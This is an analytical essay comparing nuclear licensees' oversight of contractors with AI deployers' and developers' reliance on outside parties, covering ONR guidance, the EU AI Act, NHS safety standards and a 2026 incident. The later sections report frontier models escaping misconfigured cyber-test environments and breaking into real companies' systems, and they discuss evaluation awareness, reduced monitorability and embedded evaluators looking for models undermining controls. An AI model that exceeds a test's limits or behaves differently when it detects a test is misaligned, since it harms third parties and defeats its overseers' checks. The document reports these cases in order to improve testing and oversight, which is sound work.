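A licensee must be able to check a contractor's method, data and assumptions, but need not be able to redo the analysis. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer checks a contractor's calculation of how often a plant will lose both of its cooling fans. Each fan is out of action one day in 100, so the contractor multiplies the two figures and concludes that the plant will lose both on one day in 10,000.

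The arithmetic is correct if the fans fail independently. But a reviewer who knows the plant remembers that both fans run off the same electrical supply, which fails one day in 1,000. The plant will therefore lose both fans on about 11 days in 10,000, which is 11 times the contractor's figure.

The same reviewer could ask whether the failure rate came from fans of this type. The contractor may also have assumed that somebody tests the fans every month, and the reviewer could check with the maintenance team whether anyone does.

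An inspector who wants to know whether a licensee is capable of this can pick a contract and ask the licensee to:

- explain how it decided that it needed outside expertise;
- show that it understands how the work bears on the safety case;
- explain where the specification came from;
- show how it assessed the technical quality of the bids;
- explain why this contractor suited this task;
- show how it monitored the effect on nuclear safety while the work was going on;
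- explain how it judged the finished work;
- lead the presentation of the safety case arguments to ONR.

Most of these require a person to explain a decision, which is harder to fake than a certificate, although a well-rehearsed manager could pass some of them. The Nimrod project team could have explained why it chose BAE Systems, but would have struggled to explain how it judged the finished work.

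Inspectors also look for poor work by contractors and ask what the licensee learned from it. ONR expects the licensee to have a written intelligent customer policy and to audit itself against it.

For Condition 36, ONR advises inspectors to ask the board, the manager who owns the arrangements, other managers and the workforce whether the intelligent customer function is good enough to keep control of contractors' work. Asking all four groups is useful because the workforce may not have heard of a policy that the board believes in. Inspectors may also visit the contractors, as NII inspectors did in 1999.

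### The board as customer

ONR calls the licensee's board the "ultimate" intelligent customer for work done on its behalf on the site. The board should own the policy on contractors, monitor how well their work is going and make sure somebody properly challenges any decision to outsource important work. ONR also wants board members to be trained for the role.

Most directors could not find the fault in the fan calculation, but they could ask who checked it, what that person objected to and what happened next. If the reviewer has not objected to anything in five years, the contractors may be excellent, but the board should find out whether the reviewer has the time and authority to object.

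Inspectors also consider whether a licensee would delay its programme if it lacked the people to carry it out safely and had no other plan. A board can easily say in an interview that it would, so an example of a delay it accepted would be more convincing.

### Why ONR does not insist on in-house writing

In its 2026 guide, ONR reprints Haddon-Cave's complaint about "routine outsourcing", tells inspectors to read his chapters on safety cases and says that relevant recommendations have informed its advice. But it did not adopt his remedy. In the guide, ONR expects licensees to act on safety case work "produced by others", although its announcement of the guide described a safety case as "written and owned by a dutyholder", which sounds like Haddon-Cave's view.

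The international rules are not much stricter in practice. According to ONR's summary, the IAEA requires the organisation responsible for the plant to carry out and document the safety assessment. ONR evidently thinks the licensee can still use contractors, provided that it controls the work and answers for it.

A nuclear safety case may need experts in earthquakes, metal fatigue, radiation and human error, so the usual reasons for hiring outside specialists apply strongly. A ban on contracting out this work would also be easy to get around, since a licensee could put the same consultants on its payroll for six months and count their work as in-house.

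Haddon-Cave's rule has the advantage that an inspector can check it fairly easily. Finding out who wrote a report takes an afternoon, but judging whether the licensee asked good questions about it takes much longer. A licensee could gradually lose its ability to challenge contractors and still lead presentations if the contractors prepared the slides and briefed the speaker.

ONR's guide on design authorities comes closer to the stricter view. It lists the minimum knowledge a design authority should have, including a detailed understanding of "why the design is as it is" and the ability to reproduce the design calculations if needed. But ONR adds in a footnote that the licensee will normally get the ability to reproduce calculations through a close contract with the plant's designer.

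ONR's standard is more workable for a plant that needs many kinds of specialist analysis, but a licensee probably won't keep meeting it for long if its staff only read other people's reports. They need the "hands on" practice that NII asked for in 1999, at least on the hazards that could do the most harm. Haddon-Cave's rule is better suited to long-serving equipment such as the Nimrod.

### Scarce experts

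A licensee may depend on one or two people for knowledge that it cannot easily replace, as British Energy did in several specialities. ONR expects licensees to look for such cases through a vulnerability assessment. According to ONR's baseline guide, this should identify posts that only one person can fill, people with several conflicting roles, posts held by contractors, and upcoming retirements. If someone in a post that matters to nuclear safety will be away for more than four weeks, the licensee should formally assess the risk.

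The assessment also covers contractors' experts. Suppose two people at a small consultancy understand a site's ventilation filters, and three other sites use the same consultancy. The licensee has to consider how rare the skill is, how much the work depends on knowing the site, and how quickly it could find somebody else. It might then train one of its own engineers alongside the consultants, or write a long notice period into the contract. ONR wants the licensee to follow up these actions as well as list the vulnerable posts.

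The Safety Directors' Forum, a voluntary body for the British nuclear industry, publishes step-by-step guidance in *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025). The guidance has companies decide which capabilities are core and which to outsource before they draw the organisation chart. This order is sensible because a company that starts from its existing chart will tend to justify whatever it already has. The forum also runs one group on intelligent customers and another on scarce resources, according to its *Organisational Capability Working Group* page.

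### Embedded contractors

An embedded contractor is a contractor's employee whom the licensee trains, assesses and manages under its own arrangements. ONR allows embedded contractors to be part of the core safety capability and even to act as the intelligent customer. An embedded contractor may therefore check and accept another contractor's work, though the check would be worth less if both worked for the same firm.

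ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure source of core safety capability, and expects a licensee to justify its balance of employees and others. A parent company that lends staff to the licensee should not be able to take them back without arrangements to maintain that capability.

The baseline should show which posts contractors hold. Replacing one qualified employee with another does not normally count as an organisational change under Condition 36, but ONR makes an exception when the replacement is a contractor. This exception addresses the way the English part of British Energy became dependent on contractors, one post at a time. Inspectors also watch for what ONR calls "salami slicing", making a large change through a series of small ones that each look harmless.

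### Taking over knowledge from the plant's designer

A company that is about to build its first nuclear power station cannot know as much about the reactor as the vendor that designed it. ONR accepts this, and uses the term "responsible designer" for the outside organisation that holds the detailed design knowledge. From the start, the licensee needs enough people to act as an intelligent customer for the designer's work. It also needs a plan for what knowledge it will take over and when.

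The licensee's own capability should grow through construction and commissioning, while the designer's role shrinks. ONR suggests that the licensee could stop before each new phase and confirm that it has the people it needs. An intelligent customer role should be formally handed over when it passes to somebody else. ONR says the licensee should never count the responsible designer as part of its core safety capability, however long the relationship lasts.

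The knowledge to take over includes the research behind the design, the loads it must withstand, the calculations, and the designers' assumptions about how people will run the plant. These assumptions are easy to miss in a handover of drawings, because a drawing shows where a valve is but not that the designer expected an operator to reach it within ten minutes.

The contract with the designer has to protect this knowledge. ONR wants the contract to require the designer to keep its expertise up to date and to let the licensee and ONR inspect that expertise. The designer's staff should not bypass the design authority by dealing directly with the plant's operators. The licensee also needs a plan in case the designer goes bankrupt or another company buys it, a real possibility over a nuclear plant's life.

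ONR spent three years in discussions with NNB GenCo before it concluded that the company's arrangements for Condition 36 had the essential elements. ONR could not yet tell how well those arrangements would work during construction, because the company had not built anything. ONR names the Flamanville project in France and the Olkiluoto project in Finland among the cases where decisions about contractors contributed directly to events and near misses.

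### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 inspectors visited Torness, a nuclear power station in Scotland, to check whether it had enough suitable people to supervise work that may affect safety. They also examined how the station showed that its team leaders were competent. According to ONR's *Torness* (2026), they rated supervision green, but training and the arrangements for qualified staff amber, the middle of ONR's three grades.

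NNB GenCo, the company building Hinkley Point C, had reorganised several times when inspectors examined its quality department in February 2026. They rated the company's management systems amber (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026). The condition behind that rating also covers the quality of contractors' work for the site, so a weakness in this area could affect how well the company oversees its contractors.

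A second report titled *Hinkley Point C* (2026), on a different inspection at the same site, gives a better example of an intelligent customer. The inspector found that one sample concerning suitably qualified staff fell short of expectations. A review by the licensee's own welding expert then satisfied the inspector that there were no technical concerns. A licensee without a welding expert might have had to ask the contractor whether the contractor's work was sound. The inspector rated the inspection green but recommended that a specialist colleague check staff qualifications in other disciplines.

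ONR also acts against contractors directly. After an inspection in December 2025, it served a fire enforcement notice on five contractors working together at Hinkley Point C because of what it called "significant" shortfalls (O'Hare, 2026, *Fire safety violations identified during inspection of Hinkley Point C*). The notice concerned fire safety on a building site, not a nuclear safety case, but it shows that contractors can have legal duties of their own alongside the licensee's.

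These findings do not point to a general failure. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) says that the industry again performed to the high standards ONR expects. But inspectors only sample a licensee's work, and neither the Torness inspection nor the quality department inspection was designed to test whether staff could find a mistake in a contractor's analysis. A more direct test would be to give the licensee's reviewers an analysis with known errors and count how many they find.

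### Pressure to make safety cases simpler

In 2025 an independent taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister reviewed nuclear regulation and criticised the way companies produce safety cases. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, the taskforce thought the cases had become longer, more technical and more complex, and that they burdened both existing and prospective licensees. It wanted simpler cases that licensees could use, and earlier discussions between licensees and regulators.

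In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR called the taskforce's report an "ideal opportunity" to refine its approach, but said that safety and security remained paramount. It merged two of its guides into the new safety case guide, which it says makes no fundamental change to the standards it expects, apart from new advice on artificial intelligence.

That criticism was about the documents, not the cost of keeping experts. A shorter safety case should cost less to write and be easier to challenge, because the licensee's staff are more likely to read it. But a plant has the same hazards whether its safety case runs to 100 pages or 800, so the licensee needs much the same range of expertise to judge either.

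The cost of keeping that expertise probably falls hardest on small companies. ONR makes some allowance for this by matching its expectations to the hazard. For example, it accepts a simpler process for managing reorganisations at lower-hazard sites, but the licensee must still assess the risk of each change, particularly when it plans to cut staff.

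## AI deployers: what developers tell them and what the rules ask of them

A hospital that uses an AI system to summarise letters depends on companies that know the product far better than it does, much as a nuclear licensee depends on the designer of its reactor. The developer is the company that builds and releases an AI model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. Developers publish long reports on their models, but a deployer has to work out for itself what the results mean for its patients or customers. European law will require suppliers of the riskiest systems to give deployers proper instructions, but not before December 2027. The health service in England already asks manufacturers and hospitals each to manage the clinical risks of software, though compliance is low and nobody routinely checks it.

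### What a deployer receives

The main public document is the system card, a developer's report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests run before the model's release. Its summary mostly compares Opus 5 with the company's other models. According to the summary, Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low "alignment risk" (the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions), and it shows no new worrying alignment traits.

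These comparisons help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they are less useful to a hospital, because a model that poses a very low risk of catastrophe can still copy the wrong dose from a letter.

Some developers also publish risk reports, which the system cards draw on. In its card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited its Risk Report of August 2026 and said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A deployer that read only the July card would have missed the change.

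The deployer also agrees to the developer's terms of use and may negotiate a contract with warranties. A warranty can bring compensation if the product falls short of its specification, but it doesn't help a doctor know which summaries to distrust. Under European law, how much help the developer must provide can depend on a single sentence in the terms of use.

A developer may write a safety case too, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the uses and settings the case would have to cover. The developer can argue that releasing the model is acceptable, but the argument about the hospital's letters needs facts from the hospital.

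### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale for dangerous capabilities. With "the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

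This claim is about the model in general and the most it can do under favourable conditions. The model can do far less in a summariser that only reads a letter and returns text than in one that can log in to the patient records. The developer cannot know which of these the hospital has bought, so the hospital's security staff should read the claim and ask what tools and access their own version has.

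The claim also doesn't cover ordinary reliability. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model can ever do something, while a hospital wants to know how often it gets a routine job wrong. A model could do very well on such tests and still be prone to errors with lists of medicines.

In the card, OpenAI also discusses what its alignment tests show about Astra's behaviour outside those tests, and names "evaluation awareness" as a limitation. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so good results are weaker evidence about real work than they look. The hospital cannot remove this doubt by reading the card more carefully, but it can watch what the system does with real letters, which the developer could not do before release.

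OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's use of Astra involves tools, such as running a program or searching a database. This is a real protection, and OpenAI says it is expensive. But the commitment may not cover a summariser that uses no tools, and a monitor for misaligned behaviour might miss an unintentional mistake about a dose.

The card also reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly, this means it is harder to detect from outside when Astra is doing something it shouldn't. A deployer that moved from Sol to Astra would therefore have some reason to recheck its own monitoring, even if Astra did better on every test of skill.

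OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these weaknesses in the Astra card, whereas BAE Systems did not disclose the hazards it had not finished assessing at the Nimrod handover. A customer who reads the card still has to understand why the weaknesses matter.

### From a general result to one hospital

In an invented example, a software company builds a letter summariser on a developer's model and sells it to a hospital. In the company's tests, the summariser lists a patient's medicines correctly for 98 per cent of letters. The hospital receives 1,000 letters a week, so it expects about 20 wrong lists a week.

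But 200 of the hospital's letters are scans of handwritten notes, and the summariser gets only 85 per cent of these right. It produces 30 wrong lists from the scans and 16 from the other 800 letters. The total of 46 is more than twice what the hospital expected.

Nobody has made a false claim. The model's developer tested the model, the software company tested with typed letters, and the 98 per cent figure was right for those letters. The hospital knows about the handwriting, just as the staff in the invented tank example knew about the lighter liquid.

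The hospital could find the problem with little work by having a pharmacist compare a few hundred summaries with the original letters, counting scans separately, before any doctor relied on the summaries. It might then have staff read the scans themselves, which would leave 16 errors a week for other checks to catch. The hospital could not rely on this arrangement if the developer later replaced the model and nobody repeated the comparison.

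### Instructions for use

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the "provider", which in the example is the software company. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by existing product law.

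Article 13 of the Act deals with what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. They must cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, with the measures used;
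- known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- measures for human oversight, and help with interpreting the system's output;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance;
- the computing resources and maintenance it needs, including software updates.

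Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data and give the system's performance for particular groups of people. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs, the automatic records of what it did.

If the summariser counted as high-risk, these rules would help the hospital a good deal. The software company would have to state what its 98 per cent figure measured. Handwriting is a foreseeable cause of lower accuracy, so the company should mention it in the instructions. It might also exclude scans in its specification of the input data. Such an exclusion would work like an operating rule in a nuclear safety case.

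The instructions still depend on what the provider knows or could foresee. The provider might not foresee that one clinic uses its own abbreviation for a common drug, or that a ward stopped checking the originals after a month without errors. Article 13 gives the deployer a document, but not access to the system's inner workings or the provider's help with the deployer's own tests.

### Documentation for firms that build on a model

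A deployer often doesn't deal directly with the developer of the underlying model, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to give those companies enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep that information up to date. The provider can consider trade secrets when deciding what to hand over.

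In the example, this information goes to the software company, and the hospital receives whatever the company passes on. Ward staff are told about a limitation of the model only if the company notices it, sees that it matters for letters and puts it in the instructions. ONR warns nuclear licensees about long supply chains for much the same reason.

The developer must also keep fuller technical documentation, including its testing process and results, and must give this to the EU's AI Office and national authorities only when they ask. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and certain other details, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

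Customers can also change what they buy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a firm modifying a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. This spares small firms a heavy burden. But if the software company trains the model further on medical letters, the developer's published tests were run on a slightly different model from the one the hospital uses, and perhaps nobody has a duty to repeat them all.

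A customer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to supply the new one with enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing.

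That list is close to what an intelligent customer would ask for, but the original provider does not have to supply any of it if it has "clearly specified" that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer has good reason to put that sentence in its terms. A hospital or software company that makes the change anyway would take on the provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them, so it should read the terms before it designs anything.

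The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The omnibus made breaches of this rule, and of the duty to help a new provider, punishable by fines. A buyer could use the negotiation to get test results for its own kind of data, but it may not know what to ask for if it lacks good engineers.

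### What the deployer has to do

The Act also puts duties on deployers, and Article 26 contains the main ones for high-risk systems. The omnibus did not amend Article 26, and the European Commission is to issue guidelines on how to apply it.

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. This is the closest the Act comes to making deployers write their own safety case. The omnibus lets them reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already write, and requires the AI Office to produce a template questionnaire with an automated tool. The template will help small charities, but a form that a tool helps to complete also encourages the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases.

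Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer of AI systems, high-risk or not. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union decided that this did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller firms. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have instead had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's training and the setting in which they use the system. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

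The duty in Article 4 covers people who operate the system on the deployer's behalf, so a hospital cannot avoid it by hiring a contractor. In other respects it is much weaker than the nuclear rule on qualified staff, because a deployer could comply by running a sensible course even if half the staff did not understand the material.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The delay covers Article 13 and the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27, but not Article 4 or the documentation that developers must provide under Article 53.

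The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The lack of standards is a fair reason for delay, because a provider would have had to guess what "accuracy" or "robustness" required. In the meantime, a deployer cannot rely on Article 13 to obtain instructions, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, may require them.

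The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider first sold that type and model before that date. Suppose the software company launches a high-risk version of the summariser in July 2028, as part of a medical product. If a private clinic bought the same unchanged version in 2031, the high-risk rules would not apply to that system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

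AI products rarely stay unchanged for three years, so this gap may be small. But a supplier and a regulator could easily disagree about whether replacing the model inside a product is a significant change to its design. A deployer would do better to ask for the Article 13 information in its contract than to wait for that question to be settled.

### The two English health standards

England's health service has a regime closer to the nuclear one. It has two standards for health software, both dating from 2009. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital trust, a GP practice or a social care provider. Each keeps a hazard log, writes a clinical safety case report and appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work.

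According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the manufacturer manages clinical risk from design through to delivery, and the care organisation manages it while introducing and using the software. The care organisation can draw on the manufacturer's safety case but still has to make its own.

The summariser's manufacturer might list "wrong dose in summary" in its hazard log, with the control that a clinician compares each summary with the original letter. If each comparison takes three minutes, checking 1,000 letters a week takes 50 hours, more than one person's full-time job. The manufacturer cannot know whether the hospital has those hours. If the hospital bought the summariser to save them, clinicians probably won't do the checks, and only the hospital's own safety case can record that.

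The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, so they can depart from them for good reason. Parliament has since strengthened the law to allow standards that organisations "must comply" with, from July 2025, and standards that also bind IT suppliers, from February 2026. The current versions date from 2018 and are still subject only to the "have regard to" duty, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

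### How well the standards work

Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported that NHS England had started reviewing its digital clinical safety standards in December 2024, partly because of the clinical risks of AI. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and they concluded that no other existing standard could replace them.

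They also found large gaps. Every group named missing subjects, including AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and work that crosses organisational boundaries. They wanted better monitoring after software goes live, which matters especially when the supplier can change a product's underlying model. They consistently said the means of securing compliance were insufficient, and asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspections.

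The participants knew the standards well, so their list of gaps is probably reliable. Many of them do this work for a living, so their support for keeping the standards is less surprising. Focus groups cannot show how many hospitals have a proper safety case for their software.

Research published in the journal BMJ Innovations found that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance with the two standards, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. The researchers warned that the government's ten-year health plan, which relies heavily on digital technology, "risks propagating patient harm at an unprecedented scale". EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* cites a 2026 paper by Roy-Highley and colleagues, who set out to explain low compliance. Both reports appear to describe the same research, so they count as one piece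 of evidence.

The paper left out GP practices and adult social care providers, whose compliance remains unknown. Many of them are small and seem less likely than a large hospital to employ a clinical safety officer with time to spare. Overall compliance could therefore be worse than the hospital results suggest.

Low compliance does not show that the two-sided design is wrong. A nuclear licensee has to satisfy an inspector who can stop its work, while a hospital that skips DCB0160 may never be challenged. NHS England held a public consultation on revising the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

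### Can the buyers judge what they buy?

The English health service has more people for this job than most deployers. NHS England counts thousands of clinical safety officers trained over 15 years across manufacturers and care organisations. But the number trained doesn't show how many work for the buyers, how much time they have, or whether they could find the fault in a supplier's figure of 98 per cent. The officers also trained under standards that the focus groups said do not deal adequately with AI.

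European lawmakers relaxed the literacy duty in Article 4 after organisations told them that it was too demanding, especially for smaller firms. This suggests that many deployers outside health care would struggle to pay for specialists who could examine an AI system in depth. The organisations' complaints are poor evidence that their staff lack the skill, because companies complain about the cost of most regulations.

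One response is to divide the work between a central team and each hospital. EMJ reports that the BMJ Innovations researchers wanted to balance central safety assessment with local risk management, because some risks depend on how each organisation introduces the technology. A central team could test the summariser once on typed and handwritten letters and publish both results, so that a hundred hospitals wouldn't have to repeat the test. Each hospital would still have to count its own scans and find out whether its doctors read the originals.

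Central assessment would also make it easier for a hospital to stop thinking about the product once it was approved. A hospital that did so could repeat the mistake the Nimrod team made with its independent adviser, even if the central assessment were much better.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: Article 26's duties are named but not set out. The only page with its text (S3) was opened after a refusal that said not to seek the page elsewhere, so I left it unused; if that use is cleared, the duties belong under "What the deployer has to do". The pages held no audit-office, parliamentary or procurement evidence on buyers' expertise. -->

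## 2026: AI developers that relied on outside testers

An AI developer supplies hospitals and other deployers, but it also buys safety work. Before releasing a model, it may hire a specialist firm to test how well the model can attack computer systems. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems during such tests. All four developers had used the same firm, Irregular, and the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the fault within two days of starting to look, so it had the skill to check its tester's work but had not checked it enough. It has since set stricter rules for its testers, which should make it a better customer. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but this mostly adds another outside opinion.

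### One tester and four clients

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden in a simulated network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, names Irregular as the partner whose test environment Anthropic's models had been using. Irregular confirmed the link when it told Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, that Meta's case involved the same fault as Anthropic's. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic has said whose staff started each run.

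| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the model's instructions | Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Who built the environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Who was meant to check it | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| When the tests took place | From April | Not public | Not public | May |
| How the developer found out | Its own review, 23–24 July | Irregular told it, 29 July | Irregular told it, late July | Apparently from Irregular, late July |
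| When the public found out | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August | September |

Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The connection was in fact open, because of what Anthropic called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Perhaps each company thought the other had checked it. Anthropic said that both companies could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests and read the results more thoroughly afterwards.

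Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a separate test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the second day. The earliest dated from April, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. Each incident affected a different organisation, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. In the most serious incident, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

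The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Before the summer, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts (the records of what a model did). A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Checking the network would have worked much better, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it. An engineer who tried to load a web page from one of the test machines would probably have found the fault before the first run.

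Anthropic found the fault and told Irregular about it on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company two days later that OpenAI models had also got into a real website. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular too, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper had reported it. Google's model, Gemini, got into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google therefore seems to have gone two or three months without knowing. It said it did not have to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini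 did stop in all three cases, which is to its designers' credit, but only after it had got in. The fact that it stopped also does not show whether Google had checked its tester's network.

Four large companies had the same blind spot partly because they shared a supplier, and they had few alternatives. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a CNBC report that only a small number of organisations can do advanced cyber testing of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular. A nuclear licensee in this position would have to assess its dependence on its supplier and plan for losing that supplier.

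### What Irregular has not explained

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It said that its engineers had invented a company name for one test and checked it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. Tests of this kind usually have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. Models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

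The two companies' accounts conflict on how many scenarios were involved. Irregular says the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. Changing one company name would have prevented most of the trouble if Irregular is right. But if Anthropic is right, the main fault was the open connection, which better names would not have closed.

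Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar complaint in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He thought Irregular had offered several explanations for the clash of names without saying which one applied. Irregular also didn't say how many incidents there were in total or give dates for its corrective work, so outsiders can't check whether it has done that work. It promised a white paper on safer testing but didn't say when it would publish it. Meta promised a full account of its own case.

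The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem that summer and noticed it much sooner. In a test that began on 25 July, it deliberately gave models internet access but didn't clearly tell them how they could use it. According to OpenAI, the Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. The Institute then published the number and nature of the incidents. The mistake was different, but the case shows that a tester can detect this sort of activity in days.

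### New rules for testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and by 31 August had restarted both its own and those run by outside firms, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Test machines should have no internet access by default, and somebody should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another one. During the test, a monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model acts outside the limits of the test.

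Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts, rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the test. The instruction not to access the internet would still apply.

These rules make Anthropic a more competent customer in at least two ways, because it now specifies the work more precisely and sets a standard for it. Anthropic also built a tool that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and it applies the same rules to its own tests. But the rules leave most of the checking before a test to the tester, so a vendor that misunderstood the old arrangement could also misunderstand the new one. Anthropic promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, but did not say whether its own engineers would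 inspect a vendor's network.

Anthropic's experience with its own training environments suggests that in-house checking can also miss problems. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use because of problems such as broken tasks. Its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

The other clients have disclosed less. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, sets expectations for isolation and hears about incidents. Following through would make it a better customer. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Those changes improve the supplier, but we can't tell from them whether Google would notice the next fault. The testing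 company Irregular plans to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients in writing, which should help both sides.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators.

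METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, quickly gained better terms from developers. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow categories of information but cannot block publication, and METR can say whether it thought a removal was justified. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risks, although developers give it free use of their models.

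Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. METR will examine the company's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

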